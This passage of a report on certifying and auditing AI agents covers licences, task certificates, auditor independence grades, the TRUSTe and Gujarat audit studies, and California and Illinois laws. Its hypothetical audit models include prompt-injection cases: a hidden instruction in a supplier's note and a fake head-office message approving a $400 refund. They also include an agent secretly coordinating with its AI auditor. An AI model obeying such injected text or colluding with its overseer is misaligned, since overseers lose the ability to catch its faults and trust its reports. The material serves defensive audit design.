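*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) deals with withdrawal. Its software checks for a suspension when it approves an action and again just before the action happens. If a network failure prevents it from getting current information, it refuses all high-consequence actions. The refund agent might still look up orders during an outage, but it couldn't pay anyone. The design can also suspend a single class of action, so a certifier could stop refunds without shutting down the shop's whole customer chat.

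*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing each suspension or revocation so that insurers, regulators and operators all see the same status. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists when to withdraw a certificate as an open question and notes that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as it operates.

### A professional licence for an agent

The NetX Foundation's design is the closest of these to CISSP. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a cryptographic certificate that serves as an agent's professional licence and is checked against live data about the agent's work. For the refund agent, this data might include the share of its decisions that clerks later reverse.

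The licence is part of a larger system in which different parties set the rules, do the work and check the results before any irreversible action. Participants put down a deposit, which the system can reduce after a violation. This would give someone a financial reason to care about the agent's conduct, as the threat of revocation does for CISSP holders. But the deposits are in NetX's own digital token, so the foundation has an interest in people adopting the system.

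Ruan acknowledges that the design has no standard benchmark for awarding the licence and no formal protocol for recertification, suspension or revocation. If live data showed that clerks were reversing 3% of the refund agent's decisions instead of 1%, there would be no benchmark for judging whether 3% was unacceptable, and no protocol setting out who should suspend the agent or how it could regain its licence. ISC2 has written rules for each of these steps.

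### A separate certificate for each task

Zhang and Xu argue that certification should be specific to a task. An agent with permission to compare products shouldn't automatically be able to pay for one, and permission to summarise messages shouldn't allow it to send them. The requirements would become stricter as an agent moved from handling information to taking action, and stricter again if a mistake would be irreversible, expensive or harmful to others. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

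| Task | Main danger | Possible requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Read order records | Exposing private data | Access only to the order in question; a log of every lookup |
| Refund up to $200 | Paying the wrong person | The same, plus an enforced spending limit and alerts for unusual payments |
| Change a delivery address | Sending goods to a stranger | The same logging, plus separate confirmation from the account holder |

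Separate certificates would make changes easier to manage. The address tool could go through its own assessment in June while the refund certificate stayed in force, provided the auditor checked whether the two tools together created new risks.

Zhang and Xu also propose that the agent's provider accept responsibility for actions outside the authorised scope. A user who withdrew permission would cancel the agent's credentials and stop any work in progress. A platform that suspended a certified agent in an emergency would have to set a time limit on the suspension and log the technical reasons for it. If the dispute continued, the provider could correct the problem, appeal or apply for recertification. These rules would fill part of the gap in Ruan's design, but they don't specify how many errors justify a suspension.

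### Passports and visas

Identity companies are developing credentials that establish which agent is acting and for whom. Biometric Update describes a programme from Entrust that would trace each action to a confirmed person and a unique agent, check the agent's permissions in real time and keep a verifiable record. *DigiCert supports Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform* (Gibson, 2026) describes a signed "AI Passport" that links an agent to an accountable owner. Separate "visas" define which systems, data and actions the agent may use, and for how long. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding an agent's owner, trust level and capabilities to a standard format for digital certificates.

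If the refund agent pays $180 to a fraudster, its passport helps an investigator trace the payment. But like any digital certificate, the passport gives the shop no reason to expect the agent to handle the next refund any better. The IETF draft explicitly leaves agent behaviour outside its scope. Visas do limit behaviour, much as A2AS certificates do, but they too would allow the $180 payment.

Certification still needs identity credentials. Without them, a platform that received the refund agent's certificate couldn't tell whether it belonged to the agent making the request, and a certifier that withdrew the certificate couldn't be sure of stopping the right agent.

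DigiCert's credentials work with Nvidia's OpenShell, which does the enforcing. OpenShell permits nothing by default. It checks each request for a file, network connection or credential, and these checks run outside the agent's own process. It also records whether it allowed or refused each request.

### What developers have built and tested

| Design | What exists | Published results |
|---|---|---|
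| A2AS behaviour certificates | Issued certificates and a commercial monitoring product | None for the certificates |
| Zhou's capability certificates | A working implementation | Tests of speed and of resistance to attacks |
| Ruan's agent licence | A design, with a worked example of a financial settlement | None |
| Zhang and Xu's task certificates | An economic model | Illustrative simulations |
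| DigiCert's passport with OpenShell | An integration announced in September 2026 | None in the announcement |
| Entrust's programme | A programme for selected customers | None in the announcement |

The commercial A2AS product does less than the framework suggests. When an agent violates its signed certificate, Wallarm's software flags the violation within seconds. It also proposes a rule to block such actions, but only if the business using it has enabled the policy feature. A $260 refund could therefore reach the shopper before anyone at the shop saw the alert.

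Zhou reports the most substantial results. In tests on chains of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms. The basic certificate check takes 97 microseconds, so checking 10,000 refunds would take about one second. However, Zhou works for a company and chose the attack scenarios, and seven successes are too few to establish a low failure rate.

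In three further attacks, malicious content influenced how the agents used capabilities they already had. Zhou's system did not block these attacks but traced them afterwards from its records, as one would expect from a certificate that limits an agent's capabilities but not how it uses them.

Zhou also tests whether an agent is running the model named in its certificate, by replaying recorded inputs and comparing the answers. After n matching replays, the upper bound on how often a substitute model would give itself away is

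ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, the calculation is the same as for an auditor's clean trials, so 300 matches give a bound of about 1%. The bound concerns which model is running, and a genuine model can still make bad decisions. Replay also works better for some models than others. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference across nine models in how consistently they reproduced their answers.

Zhang and Xu simulated the economic effects of certification. In a scenario based on AI-assisted shopping, certified delegation produced a net gain of $2.8 billion a year, but the direct benefit from lower risk was only $0.05 billion. Most of the gain came from developers investing more in agents once platforms could no longer exclude them arbitrarily. The figures rest on assumed values, so they illustrate the argument rather than measure a real market.

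A more useful test for the shop would be to run the refund agent twice on the same 10,000 past claims, once with enforcement on and once with it off. The shop could then count the breaches the software prevented, the valid refunds it blocked by mistake, and the customers the agent turned away after a block when it should have called a clerk.

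## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

Even when software enforces a certificate, someone has to check that the certificate sets the right limits and report honestly on what the agent does within them. The company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays that person. This conflict of interest is easiest to see at AIUC, which has several roles, but it also affects firms that only audit. The best evidence on how much the conflict matters comes from studies of websites and factories that compared certifiers' and auditors' findings with independent measurements.

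### TRUSTe's privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with the seal were safer. The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware.

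| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They still did worse when he controlled for popularity and type of domain, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

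Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A certifier that checks very little attracts applicants who want a good reputation and haven't earned one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It charged up to $7,999 a year, so it lost money whenever it refused an applicant. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none of them required a member to change anything.

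TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman's test was also broader than TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. A site that Edelman counted as untrustworthy therefore hadn't necessarily broken any of TRUSTe's rules, but a visitor who took the seal to mean the site was safe would still have been misled.

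A seal is evidence that an agent is trustworthy only if trustworthy applicants get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Suppose there are 1,000 refund agents on the market, and 100 of them regularly exceed their limits. Suppliers of these bad agents need the seal more, so 60% of them apply, compared with 30% of the suppliers of good agents. The certifier passes every good agent.

| What the certifier does | Bad agents among the certified | Bad agents among the rest |
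|---|---|---|
| Passes everyone | 60 of 330 (18%) | 40 of 670 (6%) |
| Rejects half of the bad applicants | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Rejects 80% of the bad applicants | 12 of 282 (4%) | 88 of 718 (12%) |

In this example, the certifier must reject more than half of the bad applicants before the badge is worth anything to a buyer. TRUSTe's 12% failure rate doesn't show whether its seal was worth anything, because the rejected sites may not have been the bad ones. A certifier of agents should therefore publish how many applicants it rejects and why. Researchers could also repeat Edelman's comparison by posing as customers of certified and uncertified agents and counting the breaches in each group.

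BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe, examined applicants in more detail and required them to join a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. Its rate of untrustworthy sites, 1.0%, looks much better than TRUSTe's, but it is based on only three such sites, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. BBBOnLine was also slow. It had a backlog of applicants and issued 631 certificates in total. It later closed the programme to new applicants, which Edelman thinks was because so few sites had joined. Evidently, a strict certifier can lose the market to a lax one if customers don't know the difference.

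### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves.

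The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the work cost around 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

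In a two-year trial, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules.

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20% of readings unannounced |
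| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Towards the end, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants audited under the usual rules, so the researchers could check both groups' reports. Under those rules, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in about 29% of readings. Their reports on dust from boilers were especially implausible. They put 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%, and nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit.

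The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Their competence was the same in both places, so the improvement came largely from the change in their incentives.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit.

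The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports that software now assigns auditors so that officials can't influence the choice.

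### A Gujarat scheme for agents

The retailers' association that owns the scheme for refund agents could copy most of this. Each applicant would pay the association a fixed fee, and the association would pick an auditor at random from a list and pay it. A second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the audits. An auditor that faked ten audits would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them would be repeated.

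Rechecking is easier with agents than with factories. In the trial, the typical recheck took place ten days after the audit, by which time the plant's pollution could have changed. With an agent, a second auditor can rerun the same trials on the same version. If the first auditor reported 3 breaches in 2,000 trials and the second finds 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder, because it requires a correct answer to compare their reports with. An auditor can check whether a refund exceeded $200 as easily as measure the dust in a chimney, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether an ambiguous complaint needed a clerk. A bonus for agreement would encourage each auditor to report what they expected the other to report. The association should therefore limit any bonus to breaches that both auditors can count.

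A buyer can also compare the fee with the work involved, which takes no technical knowledge. If reading 3,000 conversations takes a reviewer about a month, an audit that costs less than a month's wages can't have included that work.

The association lacks the regulator's power. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure, but a supplier who dislikes the association's random auditor can apply to another scheme or do without a certificate. Random assignment will probably work only where large buyers or insurers insist on it or the law requires it. Honest reports also need consequences, since the cleaner plants hardly changed under the new rules. An agent's supplier has little reason to fix a fault if it will keep its certificate and customers anyway.

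### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that audits of agents need finer distinctions than the usual one between independent and non-independent auditors. An auditor can have no financial ties to a company and still rely on the same AI model, or on logs the company could have edited. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

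| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider or operator, who controls the logs |
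| 2 | An outside body that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after the event, because an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the signed records |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Nobody even beforehand, because protected hardware produced the records |

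The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. Having a regulator appoint the auditor doesn't help if the shop has already deleted the $900 refund from the log.

Suppose the shop hires an outside firm (grade 2), which reads the shop's own logs (grade 1) using an AI reviewer with the same model and tools as the refund agent (grade 0). The audit gets 0, although most people would call it independent. The shop could raise the grade to 1 by having the firm use another vendor's model. The payment company's records would provide some of the protection of a grade 2 log, but only for refunds, not conversations.

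The protocol grades only the audit's independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that an auditor with three 3s will still miss split refunds if they never try splitting a refund.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

The scale for shared components has some mathematics behind it. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss it is

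p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, then p² is 0.04 and p(1 − p) is 0.16.

| Correlation r | Probability that both miss | Faults missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. At 0.5, it catches some of those faults, but three times as many get past both reviewers as would get past two uncorrelated ones.

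Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help much. The effective number of independent auditors among n auditors is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This applies to auditors the formula used to discount repeated trials of the same scenario. At r = 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.82, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

Using different vendors reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated AI-written text, so auditors of agents might do better or worse.

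The correlation also isn't enough to calculate how many faults would escape a large panel. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that correlated misses can arise in different ways. Suppose nine reviewers of the same kind each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between any two reviewers' misses. About 4.6% of faults escape the whole panel if some faults fool every reviewer, as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family might, but only about 0.9% do if faults simply vary in difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now treat the higher figure as an upper limit. Telling the two cases apart would require tests with at least three reviewers.

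An auditor can measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting faults. Suppose the auditor adds 200 faulty conversations to the refund agent's logs, and each of two AI reviewers misses 40 of them. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same conversation about 8 times. If both miss the same 24, or 12%, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

### The procurement agent and the 5.9% figure

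Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. They consider four faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note stops the agent from flagging a problem, someone submits a duplicate invoice with different payment details, an operator edits the log afterwards, and the agent secretly coordinates with the AI system auditing it.

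The table shows the probability that each audit would find and report each fault if the agent has missed it. The grades appear in the order control, components, evidence.

| Audit | Grades | Overall | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
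| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different components, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

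Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these figures from inputs they chose, without testing any agent or auditor. The 5.9% depends on two main assumptions. The first is that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, so it can catch only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. The second is that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

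The zeros don't depend on those two values, but they do depend on the assumption that an auditor with ordinary logs can never detect an edited log or secret coordination. The model also leaves out any testing the human auditors do themselves. A real internal team that phoned a few suppliers might well find the duplicate invoice, so it would be wrong to quote 5.9% as the success rate of internal audits.

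The figures for outside firms may be too high, because the model assumes that a firm the audited company hires and pays will report 90% of the faults it finds. Duflo and colleagues' data from Gujarat allow a rough comparison. Under the usual rules, about 44% of readings were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15.5% as over, or roughly a third of the violations. Under the new rules, they reported about 86% of violations. The auditors probably never measured some of the unreported violations, and factories aren't agents, so a third isn't a better estimate for AI audits. But if the outside firm in the last row reported only 35% of what it found, its 77.3% would fall to about 30%.

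The table also shows a weakness in using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade. An audit with grades of 2, 2 and 2 gets a higher overall grade than the internal team with 1, 3 and 3, but in the model it has only a 45.8% chance of reporting a hidden instruction, compared with the team's 51.6%. Control and evidence are different things, so there is no reason to expect a 2 for one to be as valuable as a 2 for the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they describe their suggested minimums for risky systems as provisional. They propose planting faults in real agents to replace the model's assumed values with measured ones.

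### AI systems as auditors

Audit firms will want to use AI because an AI reviewer could read all 900,000 of the refund agent's conversations from a 90-day period, while a human auditor can read only a small sample.

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same deception. Suppose a customer pastes in a fake message from head office that approves a $400 refund. If the agent accepts the message as real, the reviewer may too, and record that the agent acted correctly. Models also tend to rate text like their own more highly, so the reviewer may give the agent's explanation more weight than it should.

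A simple program doesn't have this problem, because it can add up the refunds on each order and flag any total above $200, however persuasive the customer was. For that one check, it deserves a 3 for components if it reads the payment data independently. But it checks only what someone wrote it to check. If the manager who set the agent's limit at $200 per payment also wrote the program, it could apply the same per-payment limit and let split refunds through, as the agent does.

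Ghanem and Al-Bander add several rules for AI reviewers. If a company won't disclose which model and safeguards a system uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A named person with the authority to withhold approval must sign the audit opinion. If anyone has measured the reviewer's performance, the report must give both the share of faults it detects and its rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every conversation would detect all the faults. Detection can be measured on the planted conversations, and false alarms on a set of clean ones.

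Each important record must also state whether the reviewer saw all of it. This rule comes from a company that used the protocol on its own system for checking public web pages. The company had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit of about 8 megabytes. A partial reading could still have a valid digital fingerprint, because a fingerprint shows only that nobody altered the record, not that the record is complete. Similarly, if an AI reviewer's software cuts conversations off after 50 messages, the reviewer will miss a refund that a fraudster obtains in the 60th.

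Buyers should ask the same questions about AIUC-1, since AI reportedly runs its tests and analyses the results. A testing model from the same family as the agent might not generate the attacks the agent is worst at resisting.

### Proposals for access and independence

An auditor also needs access to evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* how outsiders could audit the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They argue that public information is insufficient because it rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company held back bad results. Under their proposal, auditors would have access to confidential information, which could include the model's internals, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

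Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors get more confidential access and rely less on the company's word. They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

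Their main protections for independence deal with the problems that Gujarat had:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People who moved between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would hold audit firms to standards with final government approval, and could revoke their accreditation.

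Auditors would also choose their own tests instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. The proposal is weakest on payment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't commit to a method. The Gujarat trial suggests that paying auditors from a central pool is the obvious place to start.

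Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could gain work if auditing became more common. Not every author endorses every proposal, and some of the safeguards would be awkward for AIUC.

The proposals concern whole companies, so only some of them apply directly to the refund agent. The shop can give an auditor its instructions, tool code and logs, but the model's developer is unlikely to open its training records to the auditor of every shop that uses the model. It would be more practical for one well-qualified team to audit the developer and let the agents' certifiers rely on its findings. Under Brundage and colleagues' rules, the team would state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true, for example after a change to the model.

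### Do independent auditors know enough?

The obvious objection is that an agent's builders understand it best. An outsider gets less time and sees less. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Random assignment could make this worse by sending the shop an auditor who has never seen a refund agent.

Brundage and colleagues answer the concern about secrecy well by pointing out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise it. This would protect secrets but make the audit less independent if the company chose or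 ran the system, because the auditors would again be relying on the company's account.

An auditor can also depend on the developer for access, which payment reforms don't fix. AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. An auditor who expects to need access again next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year, even if a central pool pays the fee. This is why Ghanem and Al-Bander include enforceable access in their top grade for control.

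Expertise is harder to supply. Brundage and colleagues would let audit firms subcontract or form consortia, so that one firm could examine the model while another examined the company's security. They would also accredit auditors in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. The association could then draw at random from firms qualified to audit customer-service agents. Asking firms to find planted faults would be a good test for that qualification. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where clients take a long time to learn about.

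These measures still require enough qualified people, many of whom work for AI developers. A two-year cooling-off period would protect independence but keep some of the best candidates away from audits while their knowledge was fresh. Brundage and colleagues identify increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality as one of the main unsolved problems.

An audit would need fewer experts if insiders did most of the testing and outsiders repeated some of it. The supplier's engineers might run 5,000 trials on the refund agent, and the auditor would pick 1,000 of them at random to rerun on a fresh copy. Rerunning trials takes less expertise than designing them all, and it would expose invented results. It wouldn't expose a fault that the engineers never looked for, such as split refunds, so the auditor would still have to write some scenarios.

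## Government programmes that could issue or recognise certificates

A government can make a supplier accept a randomly assigned auditor, which a retailers' association can't do. It can also decide who may audit AI and how much weight an audit carries in court. By December 2026, California, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on examining AI, and six American companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Most of these programmes examine something other than the behaviour of a particular agent.

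| Programme | What it examines | Who does the examining | Is it binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Private bodies that assess AI systems and models | A state agency | No, developers needn't use these bodies | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | A state agency, relying largely on what auditors submit | Yes, for those auditors | Signed; registry due by January 2029 |
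| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks | An auditor the developer hires | Yes | Signed; audits start in January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | Yes | In force, but high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House accord | Companies' controls on their advanced models | An auditor the company hires | No | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

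### California's verification organisations

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a plan to certify AI products. Under a 2025 version recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described this protection as civil immunity.

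The refund agent could probably have qualified as an application, so this version might have led to certificates with legal force. But it would have encouraged suppliers to seek the most lenient certifier, since any designated body's certificate would have brought the same protection. Legislators eventually dropped the certificates and the presumption. They also dropped a later plan for a state commission to write the audit standards. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have set a minimum standard for complying with California law and an advanced one for safety.

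Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more modest law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, and these must cover problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor record-keeping.

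California would therefore act much like an accreditation body, checking the assessors and leaving them to examine the AI. Nobody has to hire one of these organisations, and the state must publish a statement that its criteria don't endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. If the refund agent leaked a customer's address, the shop could present its audit in court, but the customer's lawyer could point out that the shop had replaced the model since the audit.

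The law lets the assessed company pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery, but the company can still hire a more lenient organisation next year, which gives organisations an incentive to be lenient. The Gujarat trial removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random.

Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes to its funding and governance. It doesn't have to report how many systems it assessed or how many did badly. Without those figures, the state would struggle to spot an assessor that passes everyone. The agency could ask for them when it writes the application requirements.

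### California's registry of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

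To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, any accreditations it holds, and its standard audit procedure. The law requires no exam or minimum experience. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, but the agency would mostly learn that a team lacked them after something had gone wrong. Registration is therefore a weaker signal than a CISSP, but buyers could mistake it for a mark of quality because auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements.

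The rules on reports are stronger. An auditor must describe the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence behind them. It must also list anything within the scope that it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. If the shop refused to hand over its April logs, the auditor would have to mention that in the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

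Auditors can't assess their own work or take on a client in which they have a significant interest. They also can't assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

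California's rule also requires the report to suggest fixes for each fault, where appropriate. This helps the client more than ISO/IEC 42006, which forbids certifiers of AI management systems from recommending particular fixes. However, if an auditor suggests a limit of $200 per payment and the shop adopts it, the same auditor may have to judge its own advice the next year. Auditors are barred from assessing anything they "materially designed", but it is unclear whether a suggestion counts.

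The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Anyone can report misconduct, and audit firms may not retaliate against employees who do. Accountants licensed in California can instead follow their profession's rules on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

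A registry like this could be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law allows the agency to recover its costs through fees. If the final version costs the same and 100 auditors register, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which small firms probably couldn't afford.

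### The refund agent in California

Suppose the shop is in California and wants a certificate in 2029. It hires a designated verification organisation, which sends the agent 2,000 trial claims and finds three breaches. SB 813 doesn't prevent the organisation from issuing a certificate, but it doesn't define one or establish whether three breaches are too many. Any certificate would be private, like AIUC-1. The shop's customers would know that California had checked the assessor, an assurance they don't have about AIUC.

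AB 1405 might not apply to this work. The $200 limit is the shop's own rule, and breaking it doesn't normally break state law, so an audit of whether the agent keeps to the limit is probably not a covered audit. An unregistered firm could then do the audit without reporting the gaps in its evidence. If the firm also checked the controls that protect customers' personal data, which state privacy law regulates, it would probably have to register for that part.

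The shop could get around this by including AB 1405's reporting and independence rules in its contract with any assessor. These rules are a reasonable template even where the law doesn't require them.

### Illinois and the developers' own frameworks

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large developer. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of these models and no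 financial conflicts of interest.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on "frontier AI frameworks", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Since each developer writes its own framework, a company with modest commitments could get a better report than one that promised more and fell slightly short. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same problem, because a supplier picks its own objectives.

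According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, and recommend improvements. The developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety before sending it to the state and publishing it with a summary. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

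This gives the audited company a lot of control over what the public learns. A developer must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it where it safely can, but readers can't check whether the redacted text contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue.

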